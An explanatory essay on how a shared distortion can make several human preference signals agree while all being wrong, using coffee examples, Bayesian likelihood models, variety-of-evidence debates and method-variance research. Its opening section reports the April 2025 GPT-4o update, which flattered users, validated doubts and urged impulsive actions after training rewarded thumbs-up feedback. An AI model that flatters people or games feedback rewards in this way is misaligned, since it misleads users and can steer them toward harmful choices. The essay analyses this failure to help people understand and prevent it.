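# Shared distortions in human preference signals: when choices, statements, ratings and emotional reactions all err together

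## What preference signals are and how they can share an error

A preference signal, or channel, is any observable evidence of what a person wants. The four main ones are the choices people make, the preferences they state, the ratings they give and the emotional reactions they show. All four should measure the same underlying preference, but each can mislead, so people who need to infer a preference often compare several signals and find agreement reassuring. This is sound as long as the signals err for separate reasons. Sometimes, though, a single cause, called a shared distortion, pushes several or all of them away from the underlying preference in the same direction, so they agree even though they are wrong.

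### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them to excess. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

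Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that need no users, on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one candidate stood out at this stage because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

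Experienced staff had also tested the model by talking to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described this as the wrong call.

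The evidence had two separate problems. The first was that OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A high mathematics score can be accurate without measuring flattery, so the offline results had no error to correct. The company needed another test and promised to add one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an analysis by a researcher who trains language models, puts much of the blame on this failure to measure the right thing.

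The user signals, by contrast, did respond to flattery. If people enjoy agreement, that alone can raise thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side wins and return visits, so the three are not independent evidence. A larger A/B test would have made each number more precise without removing the shared error. OpenAI also used thumbs data twice, first adding it to the scores that steered the model's training and then using it to help judge the result. A model trained to collect thumbs-up clicks will tend to get more of them, whether or not its answers have improved in other ways.

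It is uncertain how much of the episode this explains. The post-mortem gives no figures for the A/B test and says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes together caused the problem. Controlled experiments on sycophancy are better evidence of what users reward. The version restored by the rollback was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

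### Four signals and five shared causes

Suppose a coffee subscription company is trying to learn whether a customer, Ruth, prefers light or dark roast.

| Signal | What it consists of | What Ruth does | An error particular to this signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | What a person picks from the options | Reorders the light roast | She taps the wrong bag |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want | Answers "light" in a questionnaire | She takes "light" to mean "weak" |
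| Rating | A score for something the person has tried | Gives the light roast five stars | She is really scoring the fast delivery |
| Emotional reaction | What a person feels or shows | Smiles at the first sip | She has just had good news |

(In these terms the user signals in OpenAI's A/B test covered two of the four channels. Thumbs are ratings, while side-by-side picks and return visits are choices.)

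The last column holds channel-specific errors, which are errors in one signal that are unrelated to the errors in the others. If Ruth taps the wrong bag, the mistake distorts her choice but does not make her smile. These errors need not be random, and collecting more of the same data may not remove them. If the courier is always fast, for example, her ratings will always be a little too high. A second signal helps because the courier's speed doesn't affect what she says when someone asks her about roasts.

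Suppose Ruth would prefer the dark coffee if she knew both coffees well and nobody were watching. Any of five causes could still bias all four signals towards the light one.

- A *framing effect* is a change in response that comes from how someone describes or presents the same options. The light roast has "award-winning single origin" on its bag and the dark has "house blend", and the words affect what she orders, says, scores and even tastes.
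- *Limited attention* is a failure to notice or weigh a relevant feature. Ruth has not noticed that she sleeps badly on the days when she drinks the light roast.
- *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered towards a conclusion that the person wants to reach. She has bought an expensive grinder for light roasts and would like the money to have been well spent.
- *Social desirability bias* is a shift in what people say, do or show towards what others approve of. She orders and drinks her coffee among colleagues who look down on dark roast.
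- *System influence* is a change in people's preferences, beliefs or responses that the system learning from them has caused. The subscription guessed early on that she liked light roast, has sent her little else for six months, and has given her no occasion to find out otherwise.

A shared cause need not affect every signal equally. We can model each signal as the sum of the underlying preference, the shared cause multiplied by how strongly it affects that signal, and an error specific to that signal. Comparing signals works well for finding the signal-specific errors, but it reveals the shared cause's effect only when that cause affects some signals much more strongly than others.

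The example also assumes that Ruth's preference is the one she would show when well informed and unobserved. A reference condition is the set of circumstances that someone treats as revealing the underlying preference, and in real cases people disagree about which to use. Ruth, for instance, may have come to like light roast after six months of it.

### How a reward model learns from human feedback

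A distorted signal misleads observers, and when developers train an AI system on it, they also build it into the product. They do this through a reward model, a model trained on human feedback to score an AI system's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in detail. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many people. They then take a language model, usually a copy of the one they want to improve, and modify it to give each answer a single number.

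Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they fit people's choices. If the chosen answer scores *d* points more than the rejected one, the model in effect predicts that a person would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of two means about 88 per cent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Once the reward model fits well, it scores the chatbot's new answers in place of people, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

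The comparison data record which answer won but not why. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement predicts winning, and the reward model will score it like any other merit. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, which can turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Lambert points out that some biases of this sort, such as a preference for long answers or certain formatting, are fairly easy to detect and reduce. Sycophancy is harder because it reflects something in the raters themselves that the labelling instructions often do not cover.

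Thumbs data differ slightly from this recipe because each click rates one answer instead of comparing two. Lambert, an outsider, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the clicks, and that the chatbot could too easily raise its score without getting better. This fits OpenAI's own view that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Why one signal is never enough, and why several may not be

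Researchers usually compare preference signals because each has its own faults. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on the human side of AI training, argues that different ways of asking people about their values will interact with human biases in different ways, and that some will produce better answers than others. Triangulation uses these differences by drawing a conclusion from several sources whose main biases the investigator believes are unrelated. The investigator treats what the sources agree on as preference and the differences between them as error.

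There is also a theoretical reason, which would remain even with unlimited data from one signal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A reward function specifies what the person wants by giving a value to every action in every situation. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is to pair any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

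Unlike that planner, their poker example is realistic. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Only the remaining two tens can beat her, by giving her opponent Bob four of a kind. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, because the odds are against Bob holding exactly those two cards. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him take a large pot, and expect to lose, because his manner suggests he has four tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with its own way of judging Bob's hand.

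Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover reward functions from behaviour, have long known a milder version of this difficulty. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed because many reward functions can yield the same observed behaviour. If the person acts optimally, an observer can resolve much of that ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can fail when the person's rationality is also unknown.

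Preferring the simplest explanation fails as well, and most of their paper is about why. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it. With a few more lines of code, that behaviour can be turned into a description of a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or of a person who wants exactly to do whatever they do and always succeeds. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Simplicity cannot even separate a preference from its opposite. If a program describes someone who pursues a goal fairly well, reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to its length, and the result describes someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

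A believable account of a person, on the other hand, has to be long. It must state how strong each bias is and explain details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. Their formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But the designer would already need to know the right answer, so this exception has little practical use.

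They conclude that an observer has to make normative assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because observation alone cannot supply these. People make such assumptions constantly. *Normative assumptions*, a post that uses the same framework, gives the example of a buyer who offers more for a product in three situations: after hearing a high but random number, after a compliment from the seller, and after a compliment that the whole world will see along with the purchase. Most people would attribute the first increase to bias, and the post treats the last as perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. The buyer's behaviour changes in the same way each time, so these different judgements come from ideas about what ought to matter to a buyer.

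Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions. Statements, star ratings and smiles are things people do, just as choices are, so the theorem applies to all four channels together as much as to choices alone. If people can mislead others about their values, they can also mislead them about whether they are doing so. Adding channels helps only if we also have a belief about how their errors relate. Trusting agreement between sources is a normative assumption of this kind, because it treats whatever the signals have in common as preference. It fails when the signals share a distortion, which is then treated as preference too. How much agreement should raise confidence can be calculated, and depends on how likely such a distortion was.

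OpenAI's A/B test has the same structure as Alice's call. Users may want candid, useful answers but have a weakness for praise, or they may want an agreeable companion and have judged competently which version was better. Both readings fit the thumbs ratings, side-by-side picks and return visits. OpenAI had in effect chosen the first reading beforehand, since its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The second is also plausible. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn version was in fact the better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. When the company released a less validating model in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had focused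 too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may well be the better standard, but OpenAI could not have learned this from the A/B data.

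## Work out how much agreement between signals proves

How much agreement between signals proves depends on how likely they were to point to the same preference if the real preference had been different. To calculate this, an investigator needs a model of how the signals go wrong. In one simple model, a shared distortion affects everyone to some degree, and extra signals improve the estimate only up to a limit. In another, the distortion is usually absent but overwhelming when it occurs, and agreement beyond a certain point weakens the case for that preference.

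### A distortion that varies in size

Suppose the coffee subscription company wants to measure how much each of its customers likes light roast, and puts all its signals on one scale. In the simplest additive model, the shared distortion affects every signal equally:

signal = preference + shared distortion + channel-specific error

Assume that the three parts are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1 across customers, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

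Each signal then has a variance of 3. Any two signals share the preference and the distortion, so their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, is 2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 2/3, or about 0.67. Without the distortion, the variance would be 2, the covariance 1 and the correlation 0.50. The distortion therefore makes the signals agree more even though it makes each one a worse measure of preference.

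Averaging *n* signals reduces the variance from their channel-specific errors from 1 to 1/*n*, but it doesn't reduce the distortion, which is the same in every signal. The error variance of the average is therefore 1 + 1/*n*, which is 2 for one signal, 1.25 for four and 1.01 for a hundred. It never falls below 1, whereas four signals without the distortion would reach 0.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are in general equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on their precision tends to be remarkably low. Here, four signals are equivalent to 1.6 signals with equally large but unrelated errors, and no number of signals is equivalent to more than two.

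An analyst who does not suspect the distortion will also be overconfident. The average of four signals has a variance of 2.25, of which 2 comes from what the signals share. If the analyst assumes that everything shared is preference, they will conclude that preference accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in the average, when it actually accounts for 44 per cent.

The covariances cannot correct this mistake. Each one equals the variance of the preference plus the variance of the distortion, and a total of 2 could be 1 + 1, 2 + 0 or 0 + 2. All three produce the same correlations, however many signals there are. Recruiting more customers gives a more accurate estimate of the total, and adding signals gives more covariances with the same total, but neither separates preference from distortion. Comparing one customer's signals doesn't help either, because subtracting one from another removes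 both the preference and the distortion and leaves only channel-specific error.

The analyst can learn more if the distortion affects only some of the signals. Suppose it affects choices and stated preferences at full strength, but not ratings or emotional reactions. The covariance between choices and statements is then 2, and every other covariance is 1. If the signals had a single common cause, the choice–statement covariance times the rating–reaction covariance would equal the choice–rating covariance times the statement–reaction covariance. Here the products are 2 and 1, so the analyst can tell that the signals have two common causes, but not which of them is the preference.

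If the distortion affects all but one of the signals, however, the products match again. Choices, statements and ratings now have covariances of 2 with each other and 1 with emotional reactions, the only undistorted signal. The covariances would be the same if one cause drove all four signals and reactions were a weak measure of it, so an analyst might well drop the reactions as a poor signal.

This assumes that the distortion varies between people. If it adds exactly one point to everyone's signals, every estimate is a point too high, but the distortion's variance is zero and the correlations stay at 0.50. Correlations depend only on distances from the mean, and the mean rises by a point too. The correlations would also stay the same if an "award-winning" label made every customer like light roast slightly more, or if flattery raised every ChatGPT user's signals by the same amount. To find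 such an effect, the investigator has to change the conditions, for instance by printing a plain label, and see whether the averages change.

### A distortion that is absent or total

Some questions are about one person and have two possible answers, such as whether Ruth prefers light or dark roast. Suppose that, without a distortion, each signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the signals err independently. But whichever roast she prefers, there is a 20 per cent chance of a distortion that makes every signal point to light.

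The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly evidence supports one answer over another. Here it is the probability of the observed signals if Ruth prefers light, divided by their probability if she prefers dark. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 4 turns even odds into four to one, or an 80 per cent probability that she prefers light.

If Ruth prefers light, all *n* signals can point to light in two ways. Either the distortion is present, with probability 0.2, or it is absent and every signal is right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8^*n*. If she prefers dark, the distortion can again produce the agreement, or it is absent and every signal is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.2^*n*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

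(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8^*n*) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2^*n*).

One signal gives a ratio of 0.84/0.36, or about 2.3. Without the risk of distortion, one signal would give 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each further signal would multiply the ratio by 4.

| Signals, all pointing to light | Likelihood ratio if errors are independent | Likelihood ratio with the possible distortion | Probability that the distortion is present |
|---|---|---|---|
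| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 3.1 | 42% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.0 | 49% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.6 | 55% |
| 10 | about a million | 1.4 | 82% |

(The last column starts from even odds between light and dark.)

The case for light is strongest after two signals and then declines. Each working signal has a one-in-five chance of error, so two would both be wrong only 4 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes coincidence unlikely. Further agreement does little more to rule out coincidence, and the remaining question is whether the signals agree because they are right or because something has distorted them. Ten working signals would all be right only 11 per cent of the time, whereas the distortion makes all ten agree every time. Agreement among all ten is therefore mostly evidence that the distortion is present, in which case the signals provide no information about Ruth.

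In the first model, agreement never reduces its own value as evidence in this way, because the analyst treats the typical size of the distortion as fixed. Here the signals are also evidence about whether there is a distortion.

The formula also limits the likelihood ratio. The numerator cannot exceed 1 and the denominator cannot fall below the probability of the distortion, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by that probability. The limit is 5 when the distortion has a one-in-five chance and 100 when it has a one-in-a-hundred chance. In practice the ratio stays well below the limit. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it peaks at about 36 with four signals and falls to 12 with ten.

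Disagreement can make the case stronger. If two signals point to light and one to dark, the likelihood ratio is 4, which is higher than if all three pointed to light, because the dissenting signal proves that the distortion is absent. Real distortions are rarely so complete, so one dissenting signal should normally reduce the suspicion of distortion without ruling it out. If all the signals point to dark, they count in full, at 4^*n*, because this distortion never produces that result. When Ruth orders and praises dark roast in front of colleagues who look down on it, her signals deserve more trust than if she did the same with light.

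OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o produced three user signals that favoured the new version. Suppose the company had thought beforehand that there was a one-in-five chance that users would favour the more flattering version whatever its quality. If the signals were otherwise 80 per cent accurate, together they would have had a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 64 if they were independent. These probabilities are invented, but even a modest chance of a shared distortion removes most of the value of agreement.

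In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect with a less extreme distortion. They imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain and a test for a trace element found in British clay. The test is wrong 30 per cent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element, and these pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests, then falls back towards 50 per cent as more positives come in.

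Gunn and colleagues base their police line-up example on experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52 per cent of the time and, the researchers estimate, an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses nearly always choose the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 per cent. If only one in ten thousand is that badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant whom the judges had unanimously condemned, although the Talmud's stated reason is that the court must leave time to find new points for the defence.

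The decline depends on the distorted signals carrying no information. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a contaminated test still works a little, confidence first falls, as contamination becomes the more likely explanation, then rises again once enough weak results accumulate. The same would happen with Ruth if her colleagues' disapproval pushed her signals towards light without completely hiding what she likes. How much information survives a distortion therefore matters as much as how likely the distortion is, and is usually harder to estimate.

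### Whether varied evidence confirms more strongly

Both models seem to favour signals with separate sources of error. This fits what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Many once regarded the thesis as a truism, but since the early 2000s several have tested it by comparing two positive reports from one source with two from separate, equally trustworthy sources. For preferences, "one source" can stand for any set of signals open to the same distortion. Which pair of reports confirms the hypothesis more strongly depends on what an unreliable source does.

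Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a reliable source is always right and that an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth. If each source has probability *r* of being reliable, one source used twice confirms more strongly than two separate sources whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1/2.

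Setting both *r* and *a* to 0.2 shows how this happens. If the hypothesis is true, a single source gives two positive reports with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², which is 0.232. If it is false, only the randomiser can do so, with probability 0.032. The likelihood ratio is about 7.3. With two separate sources, each gives a positive report with probability 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.16 if it is false, so the ratio is (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1. Two reports from one source are stronger evidence here because the randomiser seldom gives two positive reports in a row. The second report therefore makes the source more likely to be reliable, which adds weight to the first report as well.

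That reasoning suits a survey respondent who may be clicking at random, since repeating a question is a sensible check for that, but not a shared distortion, which will bias the second answer just as it biased the first. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, makes this objection using the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic fault, so the same result from the same apparatus would have done little to convince them. The official explanation was indeed a defect in the detector.

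Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a biased source. An unreliable source now either always reports positive or always reports negative. With the same numbers as before, one positive report gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a second from the same source doesn't change the ratio, because it had to match the first. Two positive reports from fully separate sources still give 5.1, and in this model two separate sources always provide stronger evidence than one source used twice.

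Claveau also considers partly independent sources. The thesis can fail for these, but only when the chance that a source is reliable is below 0.18. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, disputes this exception by showing that Claveau's measure of partial independence sometimes produces negative probabilities. With a simpler measure that varies linearly between full dependence and full independence, the exceptions in Claveau's model disappear. But some of Claveau's counterexamples involve no negative probabilities, so rejecting them requires accepting that the linear measure is better.

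Preference signals are rarely perfect, but they also rarely give the same answer every time. The model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) allows for this. Its reliable sources make random errors, and its biased sources lean towards positive reports without always giving them. In this model, the variety-of-evidence thesis fails only if the biased source has a lower ratio of false to true positives than the reliable one, which makes its positive reports better evidence.

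Suppose a reliable signal is positive 80 per cent of the time when the person has the preference and 20 per cent when they do not, while a biased signal is positive 95 and 60 per cent of the time. If a source is equally likely to be either kind, two positives from separate sources give a likelihood ratio of 4.8, and two from the same source give 3.9. The same source would give the higher ratio only if the biased signal's 60 per cent fell below about 24 per cent, and a bias that small would hardly matter. Osimani and Landes likewise conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases. They also explain why a long run of consistent reports never looks too good to be true in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The model assumes perfect reliable sources and no systematic bias, so only a reliable source would be expected to keep agreeing with itself, whereas in Ruth's case the distortion makes unanimity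 likely.

Another way to vary evidence is to test different consequences of the hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep Claveau's stuck sources and show that this kind of variety can backfire. Their numbers can describe a questionnaire that tests whether someone is passionate about dark roast by asking about two habits, such as taking dark beans on holiday. A third of passionate drinkers have each habit, compared with one per cent of everyone else. The questionnaire has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a one-in-three chance that it is biased towards "yes".

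The probability of a passion for dark roast starts at 50 per cent. The first "yes" raises it to 79 per cent, but a "yes" about the second habit lowers it to 67 per cent. Even passionate drinkers seldom have both habits, so a biased questionnaire becomes the better explanation for the two answers. The probability of bias rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent after the first "yes" and to 67 per cent after the second. Asking about the first habit again would have left the probability of a passion at 79 per cent.

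This result does not use the disputed measure of partial independence, so Landes's criticism does not affect it. Claveau and Grenier call the thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, have since found that the thesis also fails when people hold ranges of probability instead of exact ones. In that case the thesis splits into two claims, that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly and that it reduces uncertainty more, and each fails in different circumstances.

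Repeating a measurement of someone's preferences is good for exposing random answers but poor for exposing bias. Comparing signals whose errors come from separate sources nearly always helps against bias, but asking a new question through the same suspect channel does not separate the errors.

### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists found the same problem in questionnaires. Method variance is variation that comes from the measurement method rather than from the thing being measured. When two measures share it, it is called common method variance, and it can create or exaggerate a correlation between them.

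In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to look for correlation that comes from a shared method. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well, and better than measures of different traits by the same method.

The coffee company could do this with two preferences, for light roast and for fair-trade beans, each measured by a questionnaire and by purchases. Suppose the two preferences are unrelated, and that preference, method and channel-specific error each contribute a variance of 1. Then suppose a distortion of the same size affects all four measurements, such as a wish to impress colleagues who approve of both products.

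| Two measures that have in common | Correlation without the distortion | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| The preference but not the method | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The method but not the preference | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The distortion raises the correlation in the top row, which researchers usually read as a sign of good measurement. Only the bottom row reveals the distortion, and only to someone who already knows that the preferences are unrelated. If the colleagues cared about light roast and not about fair trade, the bottom row would stay at zero and the distortion would look exactly like a preference. The matrix is good at finding errors specific to one method, but an error shared by all the methods looks like the trait being measured.

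*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on organisations and behaviour, collects seven studies that divided the variance in measurements between the trait, the method and random error. On average, the trait accounted for 41 per cent, the method for 24 per cent and random error for 33 per cent. The method's share ranged from 18 to 32 per cent. If a method affected two unrelated traits equally, a 24 per cent share would by itself produce a correlation of 0.24 between measurements of them made with that method. The trait's 41 per cent does not guarantee validity, because it includes any distortion shared by all the methods in a study.

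The review also compares correlations between ratings from the same person with those between ratings from different people, using 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. The same-person correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large, depending on whether the things rated were positive or negative. Timing made less difference. Correlations between measurements taken at the same time were 0.9 to 1.4 times as large as those between measurements taken at different times. A customer who rates coffee in January and answers a questionnaire in March still has the same colleagues and the same expensive grinder, so the same influences can distort both answers.

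Some of the causes the review lists could easily affect more than questionnaires. People try to keep their answers consistent, so a customer who remembers calling light roast a favourite may feel obliged to rate it highly. Mood is another such cause. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Lench and others, which found that inducing an emotion produces correlated changes in people's behaviour, physiology and reported experience. These three kinds of signal can therefore change together for reasons unrelated to a lasting preference.

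The psychologist Paul Spector has long argued that researchers exaggerate the effects of shared method variance, and has even treated it as an urban legend. The variation in the review's figures gives this view some support. For correlations between a positive predictor and a negative outcome, the ratio of same-person to different-person correlations ran from 0.78 at the twentieth percentile to 2.81 at the eightieth, so in some cases the correlation was weaker when both measures came from the same person. The comparison may also overstate the inflation. A colleague knows less than Ruth does about what she likes, so a low correlation between their ratings may reflect the colleague's ignorance more than any bias in Ruth's.

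Method variance can also lower correlations when the measures do not share it. In the model at the start of this section, two signals without any distortion had a correlation of 0.50. Adding a separate bias with a variance of 1 to each signal lowers the correlation to 0.33, while adding the same bias to both raises it to 0.67. If the two biases have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the signals is 0.50, the same as without bias. These results follow a general rule that Podsakoff and colleagues take from Cote and Buckley: method effects inflate a correlation if they are more strongly related to each other than the measures would be without them, deflate it if they are less strongly related, and leave it unchanged if the two relationships are equally strong.

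This cancelling is unreliable, though critics sometimes take it as reassurance. *The biasing effect of common method variance* (Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, 2021) shows algebraically that random error does not always offset the inflation from shared method variance. The inflation is greatest when the true positive correlation is small. When the true correlation is negative, shared method variance makes it look weaker and can even make it look positive. For example, if people who like light roast tend to dislike dark, a habit of giving everything high scores could make the two preferences seem to go together.

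Baumgartner and colleagues also advise against Harman's one-factor test, a popular check in which common method variance counts as a problem only if a single factor explains most of the covariance among a set of measures. Even in principle, the test can't show whether several signals of one preference share a distortion, because a single factor explains all of their covariance both when they reflect only the preference and when half of that covariance is distortion.

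## Check how options were presented and what people noticed

The wording of the options and the limits of people's attention can distort several signals at once, because both act early. People evaluate their impression of an option rather than the option itself, and they build that impression from a description, a price, a label and whatever features they happen to notice. If the impression is wrong or one-sided, every signal that follows starts from the same mistake. For instance, the words "house blend" on the dark roast lead Ruth to expect a duller coffee before she has ordered or tasted anything.

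Ruth can taste the coffee and correct her impression of it before she rates it, but not before she orders it. Her order also depends on her budget and habits, which the words on the bag don't change. It therefore matters which signals an effect has changed, and whether it has changed several of them in the same people at the same time. Most experiments measure only one signal, so they cannot show whether several changed together.

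### The same options in different words

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the best-known framing experiment. People were asked to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

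*Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada (Joe and Leif, 2013), reports that 72 per cent of people chose the certain option when the wording was about saving lives, but only 22 per cent did when it was about deaths. People were randomly assigned to a wording, so the gap implies that at least half of them would have chosen differently with the other wording.

Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had developed two years earlier, explains the reversal. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters slightly less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the standard formula, in which a gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustment to probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is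 worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option has the higher value. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the certain option is worth about −438 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. The factor of 2.25 represents people's greater sensitivity to losses, but it multiplies both of the options about deaths, so it doesn't contribute to the reversal.

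The effect is real, though usually smaller than in the original experiment. *Many Labs*, a project in which 36 teams repeated well-known psychology experiments, found a standardised difference of 0.60, which Kühberger translates into a rise from 36 to 64 per cent in the share of people making a given choice. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries produced almost the same figure. The project's report, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, found that the sample and setting made little difference across the effects it tested. Changes to the problem itself matter more. In a 2018 meta-analysis that Kühberger co-wrote, the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across versions of the task.

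One objection, raised by the psychologist David Mandel, is that the wordings are not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better when the question is about saving lives. Joe and Leif later tested this explanation and found that the effect survived more precise wording. Kühberger still thinks it is a mistake to treat framing as plain irrationality, because people reasonably read meaning into a speaker's choice of words. Either way, it remains hard to infer preferences from the answers, because they partly reflect what people took the question to mean.

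Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested whether higher stakes make people think harder and resist the wording. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a version of the problem about relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points and could easily have been chance. But most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from 2020 showed an effect at least as large as the one in *Many Labs*. In Gaines's own sample, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19. That group was small and the result uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that personal involvement protects people from the effect of wording.

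The disease problem is usually classed as a choice, but it is close to a stated preference because nobody's choice has any consequences. Tversky and Kahneman also found reversals in choices about money, including real money. In their abstract, they compare the effect of a frame to the effect of a viewpoint on how an object looks. This comparison shows why framing is dangerous for triangulation. Someone who sees a building only from the front can describe it, sketch it and photograph it, and the three records will agree, but none will show the back.

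Wording also affects ratings. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate several qualities of ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People gave the beef better ratings when it was labeled "lean". The gap narrowed when they tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth's explanation is that people average what the label suggests with what they taste, so the more informative the taste, the less the label affects the rating. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the "lean" wording raised people's estimates of how likely they were to buy the beef.

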